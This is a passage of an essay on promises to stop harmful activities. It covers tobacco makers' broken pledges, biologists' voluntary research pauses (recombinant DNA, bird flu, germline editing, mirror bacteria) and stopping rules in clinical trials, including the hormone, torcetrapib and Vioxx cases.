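By 1970 Wakeham saw the purpose of the council's research differently. He wrote that the industry was interested in evidence that it believed "denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes disease". In 1971 Joseph Cullman, chairman of Philip Morris, said on national television that the company did not accept that cigarettes were hazardous. Bowling repeated the promise to stop in 1972. Wakeham testified at the trial in Minnesota in 1998 that he had not known of any industry conspiracy to suppress research (Stawicki, 1998, *Wakeham denies any tobacco industry conspiracy to suppress research*). But even without a conspiracy, a company that looks only for reassuring evidence is unlikely to find the harm that would oblige it to stop selling its product.

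### What the court found

The US government sued the cigarette makers in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law, accusing them of a long-running fraud. Judge Gladys Kessler heard 84 witnesses and issued an opinion of more than 1,600 pages in August 2006. The Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth* quotes her as writing that the companies had sold "their lethal product with zeal, with deception".

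Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence linking smoking to disease grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. She also found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before then, while publicly denying the link. If her account is right, Weissman's condition was met before 1964, since it required only a thought that the product was harmful, and Bowling's was met in 1964, eight years before he stated it.

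Kessler found too little proof for the government's allegation that the companies had purposely kept safer cigarettes off the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The case concerned fraud, so the courts did not have to decide whether an executive's promise to stop bound his company. They did not order anyone to stop selling cigarettes or give up past profits. Kessler did order the companies to publish corrections, which appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018 after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

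### Acceptance without a halt

The companies were slow to admit that smoking causes disease. Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, was the first to do so, in 1997. In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema. Four months later, in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission about a shareholders' resolution, the company denied that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness. It had reported the scientists' view without endorsing it. In October 2000 it changed the wording to say that it agreed.

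Philip Morris now said publicly that it believed its product was harmful. This met the condition of even Wakeham's 1976 version of the promise, but the company went on selling cigarettes. So did Philip Morris International, which became a separate company in 2008. Cigarettes still made up 86 per cent of that company's business when it launched a campaign urging British smokers to quit, according to Butterworth (2018), in *If Philip Morris really wants people to stop smoking they should stop*. Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International* describes the company's later promise of a "smoke-free future" in which it will eventually stop selling cigarettes. This depends on smokers switching to its other products, so the company would stop selling cigarettes only after losing most of its cigarette business.

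Cigarette makers can argue that the old promise had become obsolete because cigarettes are legal, everybody now knows the risk, and a free society lets adults take risks with their own health. This argument has some merit. A sudden halt at Philip Morris would have sent most of its customers to Reynolds, with little benefit to anyone's health, and Congress could have banned cigarettes if it wanted to. These are fair reasons to think Weissman should never have made the promise.

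These are poor reasons to say that the company kept its promise. Weissman spoke of a product harmful to consumers, and a warning does not make cigarettes harmless. The appeal to choice also depends on smokers having been informed, which the companies had worked for decades to prevent. In a 1970 survey for Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or did not know. Many smokers were also not choosing freely, because nicotine is addictive. Kessler found that the industry had known this and denied it.

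In May 1995 Philip Morris recalled cigarettes across the United States because contaminated material had got into a small percentage of filters. *Philip Morris Did Stop Selling Marlboro Cigarettes in 1995* (2024), from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reproduces the company's statement, which called the recall "pre-emptive and precautionary" and described the danger as "temporary discomfort to smokers". The company could evidently stop sales quickly on modest evidence of a minor harm. Unlike the harm from smoke, however, this was a problem the company could fix before resuming sales.

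A company may withdraw a promise that it comes to think mistaken, but it must do so openly and before the promise falls due. The verdict on Philip Morris is "broken" because it did neither. It repeated the promise after the scientific consensus of 1964. Weissman was chairman and chief executive from 1979 to 1984, according to SourceWatch's *George Weissman*, so he had the authority to carry out the promise he had made.

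## Biologists who stopped their own experiments

On at least three occasions, biologists have stopped certain experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were, and have described, more or less clearly, what would have to happen before the work resumed. DuPont and Philip Morris, by contrast, promised to stop if somebody later showed that their products did harm. Because everyone admitted that the biologists' experiments carried unknown risks, nobody could spend years arguing that the condition for stopping had not been met, and the arguments were instead about when to restart. In a fourth case, the editing of human embryos, a scientist went ahead although the conditions for doing so had not been met.

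### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

By the early 1970s biochemists could cut DNA with enzymes and join the pieces to DNA from another species, making what they called recombinant DNA. To copy a piece of DNA, they usually attached it to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry and duplicate, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

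In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*. Pollack worried that the result might cause cancer in people. He and a colleague drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg gave up the experiment voluntarily. By 1974, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, other scientists were requesting plasmids for the kind of tumour-virus work he had abandoned, and Berg recalled being "really shocked".

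The National Academy of Sciences had by then put Berg in charge of a committee on the subject. In April 1974 the committee met and planned an international conference for the following February, but its members realised that some of the riskiest experiments would be finished before the conference took place. Attempts to splice herpes DNA into plasmids were imminent. The committee decided to ask publicly for a delay.

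On 26 July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

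The eleven signatories were less strict about a third kind of work, linking animal DNA to plasmids. They wrote that such plans "should not be undertaken lightly", but did not ask anyone to defer them. Three of the signatories, David Hogness, Ronald Davis and Herbert Boyer, already had unpublished results from joining fruit-fly DNA to bacterial plasmids or viruses. There was a scientific case for treating this work differently, since a tumour virus is a more obvious danger than a fly's genes. Still, the distinction allowed some of the committee's own current work to continue. The first deferral, however, covered work close to what Boyer and another signatory, Stanley Cohen, had done when they built plasmids carrying antibiotic resistance.

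The committee described the end of the halt in two ways. Near the start of the letter, the deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. In the last paragraph, it was to last until there had been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The second version is easier to satisfy, because even a failed attempt would count, and neither version required anyone to show that the experiments were safe.

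Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed" and as the first voluntary one in the history of science. The evidence that everyone complied is mostly that no breach came to light. Berg's committee had no inspectors and no penalties. But biologists normally get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publishing a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach to every colleague who had complied. Widespread cheating by university scientists is therefore unlikely, though this reasoning applies much less to laboratories that never meant to publish.

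About 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, three working groups had made preliminary assessments of plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from higher organisms. In their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the participants wrote that they were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment should still wait.

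The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. They required specially weakened bacteria for some experiments and prohibited others. They applied to research the NIH funded, so a scientist who ignored them could lose a grant.

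The halt lasted about seven months for most of the deferred work. The scientists restarted largely because they had agreed on containment, one of the two conditions in the letter, and much less because they had learned how dangerous the molecules were. By the letter's terms, they kept the promise. It is also unusually clear that the promise caused the delay, because no law required it and laboratories were ready to do the experiments.

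### The bird flu pause of 2012

The next halt began after the contested experiments were finished. In the early 2000s the H5N1 strain of bird flu killed more than 60 per cent of the people it was known to have infected, but it seldom spread between people. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread more easily between mammals. The researchers wanted to find genetic changes that health authorities could watch for in wild strains.

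Both groups submitted papers in 2011, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the journals' editors asked for a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government. The board feared that somebody could use the details to make a weapon. It asked for a delay in publication while it examined the danger, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

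In January 2012 the main researchers behind the two papers and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* quotes its terms. The researchers would do no work leading to H5N1 viruses "that are more transmissible in mammals", and no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They described the purpose less precisely, as allowing time "to find the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" arising from the work. They defended the experiments as safe and important, and said they were responding to an intense public debate.

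When the 60 days ended, the researchers extended the pause for almost eight months. Three of the leading flu scientists then called for the work to resume, arguing that the conditions for it "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. In January 2013, a year after the first announcement, the original 39 signatories and one new one declared the pause over. They kept it in place for research in the United States and US-funded research elsewhere, because US officials had not yet settled their rules.

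The scientists who wanted to do the experiments therefore decided when the general pause ended, although they left part of the decision to a government that paid for much of the research. An outsider could not easily have shown that they were wrong to resume, because nobody can measure whether "the best solutions" have been found. But they could have restarted in March 2012 and instead stayed stopped for about six times as long as they had promised, which suggests that the pause was more than a gesture.

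It is harder to say that the promise caused the halt. The flu researchers were already under heavy public criticism and may have paused in the hope of avoiding stricter controls. The pause also did not settle which experiments are too risky to do. When the American government issued a new policy on research with dangerous pathogens in 2026, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who favoured tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would cause confusion.

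### The edited babies of 2018

The flu pause covered a field small enough for its main researchers to sign one letter. Gene editing was already spreading to laboratories everywhere when scientists tried to restrain its use on embryos, eggs and sperm. Such changes are called germline edits, and the resulting person can pass them on to children. In December 2015 the American, Chinese and British science academies held a summit on the subject in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, chaired it.

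The summit's organisers declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy, weighing the risks against the benefits and the alternatives, and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* quotes both conditions. The organisers allowed basic research to continue and ruled out, for the time being, only starting a pregnancy.

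On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to disable CCR5, a gene HIV uses to enter cells. He told a second summit in Hong Kong that week that more edited children were on the way. The girls' father carried HIV, and He presented the edit as protection for them. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, specialists immediately responded that doctors already had ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus.

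He Jiankui had met neither of the 2015 conditions. According to the HIV review, he had not adequately reported unintended changes to the embryos' DNA or his earlier work on animals. The review also faults the parents' consent, because his team offered them treatment, care and allowances worth $40,000 in total and didn't discuss other ways to prevent infection. He had worked in secret, so society had no chance to form a broad consensus about his plan.

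It is less clear whether this was a broken promise. He had not made the 2015 statement, and its organisers could not make it on his behalf. They had expressed a professional norm, which *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* describes as legally non-binding and reliant on the good faith of scientists. The Berg letter was also non-binding, but Berg's colleagues had to persuade only a small field and keep it in agreement for a few months. The germline statement had to restrain every capable clinic in the world indefinitely, and a single defector was enough to defeat it. His colleagues condemned him, but the punishment came from a Chinese court, which sentenced him in 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

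The organisers of the Hong Kong summit said that the risks were still too great for clinical trials, but that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. This sounded too permissive to some scientists. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others soon called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, but supported research on embryos and the editing of ordinary body cells.

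### Mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

Most recently, biologists have held back from making *mirror bacteria*, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Given suitable food, it should work just as an ordinary bacterium does, but other organisms might have little defence against it, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Most antibiotics, and the viruses that infect bacteria, also depend on molecular shape.

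Several teams had begun working towards mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy" them, as Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror*. European and Chinese public funders supported related projects.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on the dangers of biotechnology, was at first only vaguely worried about mirror cells. As their synthesis became more plausible, he took his concern to the funder Open Philanthropy, which brought researchers working on mirror cells together with immunologists, ecologists and plant biologists.

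The group searched the scientific literature for a reason to dismiss the danger. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told The New York Times (2024). "And we failed." Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had found the idea of a mirror cell "inherently incredibly cool", but she and her colleagues abandoned their work on it. "We're saying, 'We're not going to do it,'" she said.

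In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not pose extraordinary dangers. They included organisms designed to survive only in a laboratory, because accidents happen and another scientist could remove the safeguard. They also asked funders to refuse such work, and proposed preventing anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins. A scientist willing to ignore his colleagues, as He Jiankui was, would then still face several slow and expensive steps. The group recommended no new limits on ordinary research with mirror molecules, some of which may become long-lasting drugs.

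Institutions have responded unevenly. In 2025 participants at a conference held fifty years after Asilomar signed a similar statement, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders have ruled out funding work aimed at mirror life, including Renaissance Philanthropy, which explained its decision in November 2025. Two large British funders have not. UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of risky research, but the agency says it will fund such research if applicants manage the risks properly. Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* requires a risk assessment but contains no ban.

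In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience said he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium on work aimed directly at mirror life, which he called "a simple ask". Limits on components are harder to agree on. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture but would also remove a large obstacle to making a mirror cell. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a working group to recommend where to set limits. For now, scientists appear to be refraining from making mirror life. Ireland knew of no group trying to make a mirror organism in July 2026, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirmed that November that nobody had made one.

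### Who had to prove what

Berg's committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". It treated the lack of final proof as a reason to wait, whereas the cigarette makers had treated it as a reason to carry on. The halt did not require proof that the experiments were dangerous, and adequate containment was enough to end it, without proof that they were safe.

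The flu researchers did not say who had to prove the work safe or unsafe. They waited for a debate to end and for governments to set rules, and no experimental result could have required them to continue the pause.

The 2015 organisers put the burden on whoever wanted to proceed with germline editing, but that burden soon began to weaken. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had shifted from the view that nobody should edit the germline while the risks were unknown to the view that scientists could do so once they had measured the risks accurately. The two views are logically close, but in practice the later one leads people to ask how to edit the germline rather than whether to do it.

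The burden of proof is heaviest for mirror life, which requires compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Although nobody may build a mirror organism, scientists can safely test parts of the argument by, for example, exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or simulating whether antibiotics would bind to mirror targets. The first simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. The claim about immunity is less certain, because some of the sugars that immune systems recognise already vary in handedness between species.

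Adamala and colleagues did not say who would judge whether such evidence is compelling, just as DuPont had not said who would judge whether evidence was reputable. But DuPont could keep selling CFCs while the question stayed open, whereas an unresolved argument about mirror bacteria means they are not made.

Stricter requests did not produce better compliance, since scientists observed Berg's modest one and He Jiankui ignored one that demanded much more. He Jiankui could gain from finishing the forbidden work before his peers knew about it, while a molecular biologist in 1974 mostly could not.

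### How much the scientists gave up

A sceptic can say that these biologists gave up little. Berg's colleagues postponed two types of experiment for a few months and carried on with the rest of a very promising field. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their results. The mirror-life researchers gave up something they thought was at least a decade away, and some scientists doubt that anyone could make a mirror organism soon, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Adamala and colleagues also judged the benefits to be limited, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. An academic who drops a project usually keeps a salary and a laboratory and can move to a neighbouring question, whereas Philip Morris had no neighbouring business of comparable size.

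The scientists had something to lose. Credit in science goes mainly to whoever publishes first, so a researcher who delays even briefly can lose credit for a discovery to a rival who does not wait. Berg's committee warned that compliance might mean abandoning some worthwhile experiments. The flu researchers suspended a main line of their work for a year, with staff and grants tied to it. Several of the mirror-life authors had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, according to the research institute JCVI, and at least one programme had millions of dollars in public funding. Nobody knows what the abandoned work would have found, so some of the loss cannot be measured.

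The reply is most convincing for 1974. The experiments were easy, several laboratories were about to do them, and a scientist who kept quiet and carried on might have beaten Berg to the result. It is least convincing for mirror life, where the temptation is still small. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that continued progress could make mirror organisms cheaper and simpler to build, allowing more people to try. If that happens, abstaining will become harder, and many of the people able to build mirror organisms will never have agreed not to.

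## Stopping rules in clinical trials

The biologists who paused their own experiments mostly did not say which result would keep them from resuming or who would judge it. In a large drug trial, the sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, specifies beforehand who will review the results, when they will do so, and how bad the results must be to raise the question of stopping the trial.

Each patient in such a trial is randomly assigned either the drug or a comparison treatment, often a dummy pill called a placebo. Most large trials are also double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. Blinding keeps people's hopes for the drug from biasing the results, but it also hides harm. Some patients with heart disease will die during any long trial, and a doctor who loses one can't tell whether the drug was to blame. Only comparing deaths in the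 two groups can show that, so someone has to see the results by group while the trial is still running.

### The committee that sees the results

That is the job of a *data monitoring committee*, also called a data and safety monitoring board, which consists of outside doctors and at least one statistician. Advisers to the NIH proposed such committees in 1967 because they thought the people who design and run a trial could not be fully objective about early signs of trouble. Drug companies did not widely adopt them until the 1990s.

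American trial sponsors follow guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale. The current guidance is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). A draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), keeps the same basic arrangement, but in July 2026 the FDA still listed it as neither final nor in effect. Both documents are recommendations. Regulations require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, though the draft strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness.

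The sponsor or the trial's steering committee appoints the members. The draft advises that members should have no financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors beyond their pay for this work, and it warns against choosing anyone with strong views about the treatment. The members and the sponsor agree on a written charter for the work before the first look at the data, and ideally before the first patient enrols. An independent statistician prepares the figures for each group, and the members discuss them in a closed session. The sponsor normally receives only a recommendation, which is usually to continue the trial.

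The committee judges whether the trigger for stopping has been met, but its advice does not bind the sponsor, who makes the final decision. A sponsor would still find it hard to ignore a warning quietly. The committee keeps minutes, which the FDA may request after the trial, and the sponsor must investigate any safety warning and report it if the drug may well be the cause. One weakness is that the sponsor chooses and pays the committee's members, who may hope for more such work. Still, they have much less to lose from bad news than the sponsor does, or than an AI developer does when it judges its own models.

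### Why repeated looks need a stricter limit

Statisticians judge whether a difference between two groups could be luck by dividing it by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance. The result is called *z*. If the drug does nothing, *z* will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5 per cent of the time, and researchers conventionally treat a value outside that range as a sign of a real effect.

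This works for a single test. A committee that looks five times at evenly spaced points, and stops the first time *z* leaves that range, will raise a false alarm in about 14 per cent of trials of a useless but harmless drug. Five separate trials would give at least one false alarm 23 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations with false alarm rates above 8 per cent for two looks and 11 per cent for four.

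Abraham Wald published an early solution in 1945, for testing the quality of wartime production. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, it never caught on in medicine, possibly because a trial run on Wald's method might never reach a decision. Later statisticians fixed the number of looks and raised the limit at each one. In the widely used O'Brien–Fleming version, which *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* sets out, the value of *z* needed at look *k* out of *K* is

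*z* = *C* × √(*K*/*k*)

where *C* is a constant that holds the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial to the chosen level. For five looks and an overall level of 5 per cent, *C* is about 2.04.

| Look | Share of the data | *z* needed | Chance of a *z* this extreme at this look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | about 1 in 800 |
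| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | about 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | about 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | about 1 in 24 |

Early results rest on few patients and vary widely, so stopping at the first looks requires an overwhelming difference. The limit at the final look is barely above 1.96, so a sponsor gives up very little by allowing the early looks. Stuart Pocock's rival method uses the same limit, about 2.41, at all five looks. This makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to its end needs a clearer result.

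A committee that has agreed to be guided by a stopping limit still uses its own judgment when a trial crosses it. According to the 2006 guidance for sponsors, the committee will usually recommend stopping at that point but is "not obligated" to, because a drug may cross the limit for benefit just as worrying side effects appear.

### Less proof for harm than for benefit

O'Brien and Fleming's limits guard mainly against declaring too soon that a drug works. Sponsors often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm, and the FDA says it is "usually appropriate to demand less rigorous proof" in such cases.

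If a committee wrongly concludes that a drug works, doctors may give it to many people who will get only its side effects. If it wrongly concludes that a drug is harmful, future patients lose a useful medicine, but the volunteers in the trial are no worse off than if they had never joined. No one has to prove that a new drug is dangerous to keep it off the market, because the company must first show that it is safe and effective. Unlike DuPont or Philip Morris, the company cannot sell its product while the evidence is in dispute.

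If a drug seems to be preventing heart attacks but may be damaging the liver, the committee may want to continue the trial to measure the liver damage more exactly before giving up the benefit. The FDA therefore advises letting the committee see data on effectiveness as well as safety, and telling it which group received the drug.

### The hormone trial of 2002

Doctors had hoped that hormone pills taken after the menopause would protect women against heart disease. In the Women's Health Initiative, a large NIH-funded American study, researchers tested this on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had not had a hysterectomy. Between 1993 and 1998 they randomly assigned each woman to a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo, and planned to follow the women for an average of 8.5 years. Under the protocol, heart disease was the main measure of benefit and breast cancer the main measure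 of harm, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*.

The monitoring board advised in 2000 and again in 2001 that the women be told that protection against heart disease now looked unlikely, according to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, an account of a similar trial in Estonia. The board let the trial continue because the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

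In July 2002 the researchers stopped the hormone trial on the board's recommendation, after an average of 5.6 years of treatment. Breast cancer had passed its preset limit, and an index combining the main diseases that the hormones might cause or prevent showed more harm than benefit. The rules required both conditions so that the board would not end the trial over one harm that benefits might outweigh.

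*State of the evidence 2017* gives the hazard ratio for breast cancer when the trial stopped as 1.26, meaning that women on the hormones were developing it at a rate about 26 per cent higher than women not taking them. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.00 to 1.59, so it just included no effect. The board's own test gave extra weight to cancers found later in the trial, since a drug that causes cancer usually takes years to do so. Its result was more decisive, with a *z* of 3.19 against a limit of 2.32.

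The halt applied only to the combined pill. Another 10,739 women, who had had hysterectomies, continued taking oestrogen alone or a placebo until February 2004, when the NIH ended their trial because of strokes and a lack of benefit to the heart. Breast cancer turned out to be less common among the women on oestrogen alone than among those on the placebo, with a long-term hazard ratio of 0.79 according to *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*. If the board had treated the two pills as one product in 2002, it would have stopped the second trial over a harm its participants did not face.

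This case is a fairly weak test of whether organisations keep their promises to stop. The NIH had spent a great deal on the trial and wanted an answer, but it did not sell the pills, so it had no sales to lose by stopping.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer had far more to lose in 2006. It was then the world's largest drug company, and its cholesterol drug Lipitor brought in about $13 billion a year but would lose patent protection as early as 2010. Pfizer hoped to replace much of that income with torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, or "good", cholesterol.

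In the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers gave 7,533 patients at high risk of heart disease torcetrapib with Lipitor, and 7,534 similar patients Lipitor with a placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE* (2010). Pfizer planned to follow them for an average of 4.5 years. The monitoring board reviewed deaths and other major events every month. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reported that the board's preset limit for acting on a difference in deaths was a *p*-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only once in a hundred tests.

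In late October 2006 the board completed a full quarterly review and let the trial continue. On Friday 1 December it counted 82 deaths among the patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the others. With two groups of nearly equal size, *z* is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of all the deaths:

(82 − 51) / √133 ≈ 2.69

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.007, just past the limit. By the same rough method, 81 deaths against 52 would have fallen just short. The trial was about a third of the way through its planned length. Under the O'Brien–Fleming schedule above, a *z* of 2.69 in the drug's favour would not have stopped the trial even at the second look. A looser limit, at the ordinary 5 per cent level, would have needed a gap of only 23 deaths out of 133. It might have ended the trial sooner, but with monthly reviews it would also have produced many more false alarms.

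Berenson (2006) reports in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* that the board telephoned a senior Pfizer scientist on Friday evening. By eight the next morning the company's leaders were discussing the news on a conference call, and less than three hours later they decided to stop. That afternoon Pfizer began telling the 100 hospitals and clinics running the trial, and in the evening it announced that it was abandoning the drug. The board had recommended ending only one trial, but Pfizer stopped every torcetrapib trial and the whole development programme (Pfizer, 2006).

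Nobody at Pfizer had expected the trial to be stopped. On the Thursday before, its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, had told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important advances against heart disease in decades. Philip Barter, who chaired the trial's steering committee, said that the board was "the only body with access to the unblinded safety data". This was useful because Pfizer's managers could not get used to the gap in deaths as it widened month by month, or find reasons why it might close.

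Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) later reported in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* that, after a year, the drug had changed patients' cholesterol as Pfizer wanted, raising HDL by 72 per cent and lowering LDL, the harmful kind, by 25 per cent. But the risk of death had risen by 58 per cent (confidence interval 14 to 119 per cent), and the researchers could not explain why. Pfizer had given up its most promising drug in less than a day because of an unexplained statistical link, the kind of evidence that cigarette makers had dismissed for decades.

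Berenson put the company's lost investment at nearly $1 billion, while the NZ Herald put it at $800 million. Pfizer's shares closed 11 per cent down on Monday, which took $21.3 billion off its value, according to The Independent. But most of these losses came from the drug's failure rather than the decision to stop. The FDA was very unlikely to approve a heart drug that killed more patients than it saved, so continuing would mainly have added to the costs and the deaths. Pfizer honoured its commitment, and the rules on selling medicines had made that by far the most sensible choice. The committee helped by revealing the failure when it did, since nobody else could see the results.

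### Whether stopping early exaggerates the effect

Critics of stopping rules object that trials stopped early tend to overstate the effect that led them to stop. Results fluctuate as patients accumulate, and a trial is most likely to cross a stopping limit when chance has pushed the estimated effect up. Trials that use O'Brien–Fleming limits cannot avoid this tendency, because it follows from how the limits are calculated.

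Suppose a drug saves three patients in every hundred, and a completed trial would measure this with a standard error of one patient in a hundred. At the second of five looks, with 40 per cent of the data, the standard error would be √(5/2), or about 1.58. The trial would stop if the measured benefit reached 3.23 standard errors, which is 5.1 patients in a hundred. About 9 per cent of trials following this rule would stop at the second look, and all of those would overstate the true benefit by at least 70 per cent.

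Statisticians can partly correct for this with estimates that take the stopping rule into account. The correction matters most when a trial stops for benefit, because doctors then have to weigh the size of the benefit against cost and side effects. Stopping early also leaves less evidence about how long the benefit lasts and about side effects that take longer to appear.

A trial stopped for harm can also exaggerate the size of the effect. The torcetrapib trial crossed its limit so narrowly that the true increase in deaths may well have been smaller than 58 per cent, and nobody could ethically resume the trial to find out. In the hormone trial, the estimate of cancer risk hardly changed, from 1.26 at the stop to 1.28 in long-term follow-up, with a narrower interval of 1.11 to 1.48. This is reassuring but only a partial check, because the later figure includes the cancers that led to the halt.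 The decision to stop giving people a drug depends much more on whether it does net harm than on the exact amount.

### Vioxx and the limits of a stopping rule

A stopping rule protects the people in one trial from harms that the committee can count. It is of little use against rare harms. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 would have had almost an even chance of not appearing among the 7,533 people taking torcetrapib. A stopping rule also does not protect patients outside the trial. The combined hormone pill stayed on sale after 2002, with stronger warnings, and women and their doctors decided whether to go on using it.

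Merck's painkiller Vioxx was also on sale when the first serious warning came. Merck had launched it in 1999 as an arthritis drug that would be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000 the company had the results of a trial in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, half of whom took Vioxx and half naproxen, an older drug. The Vioxx patients had fewer serious stomach problems but several times as many heart attacks. The trial's monitoring board had noticed the excess of heart trouble during the trial and had let the trial continue.

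Merck argued that naproxen had protected the hearts of the patients who took it, and that Vioxx had done no harm. The trial had no placebo group, so its results could neither rule this out nor show that Vioxx was safe. Merck kept selling the drug, and a warning about heart attacks was added to the label in 2002.

Merck began a trial to see whether its drug Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Among about 2,600 patients, those on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. In September 2004 the monitoring board advised Merck to stop the trial. Within about a week the company withdrew Vioxx from sale worldwide, giving up some $2.5 billion a year.

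Merck therefore acted almost as fast as Pfizer once a committee had told it to stop a placebo trial. In the four years before that, it had no preset limit for a drug already on the market, and no outside committee was responsible for deciding whether Vioxx as a product had become too dangerous. The burden of proof had also shifted. Before approval, Merck had to satisfy the FDA that Vioxx was safe enough to sell, but afterwards it could keep selling the drug while doubts about its safety were unresolved, as DuPont had kept producing CFCs.

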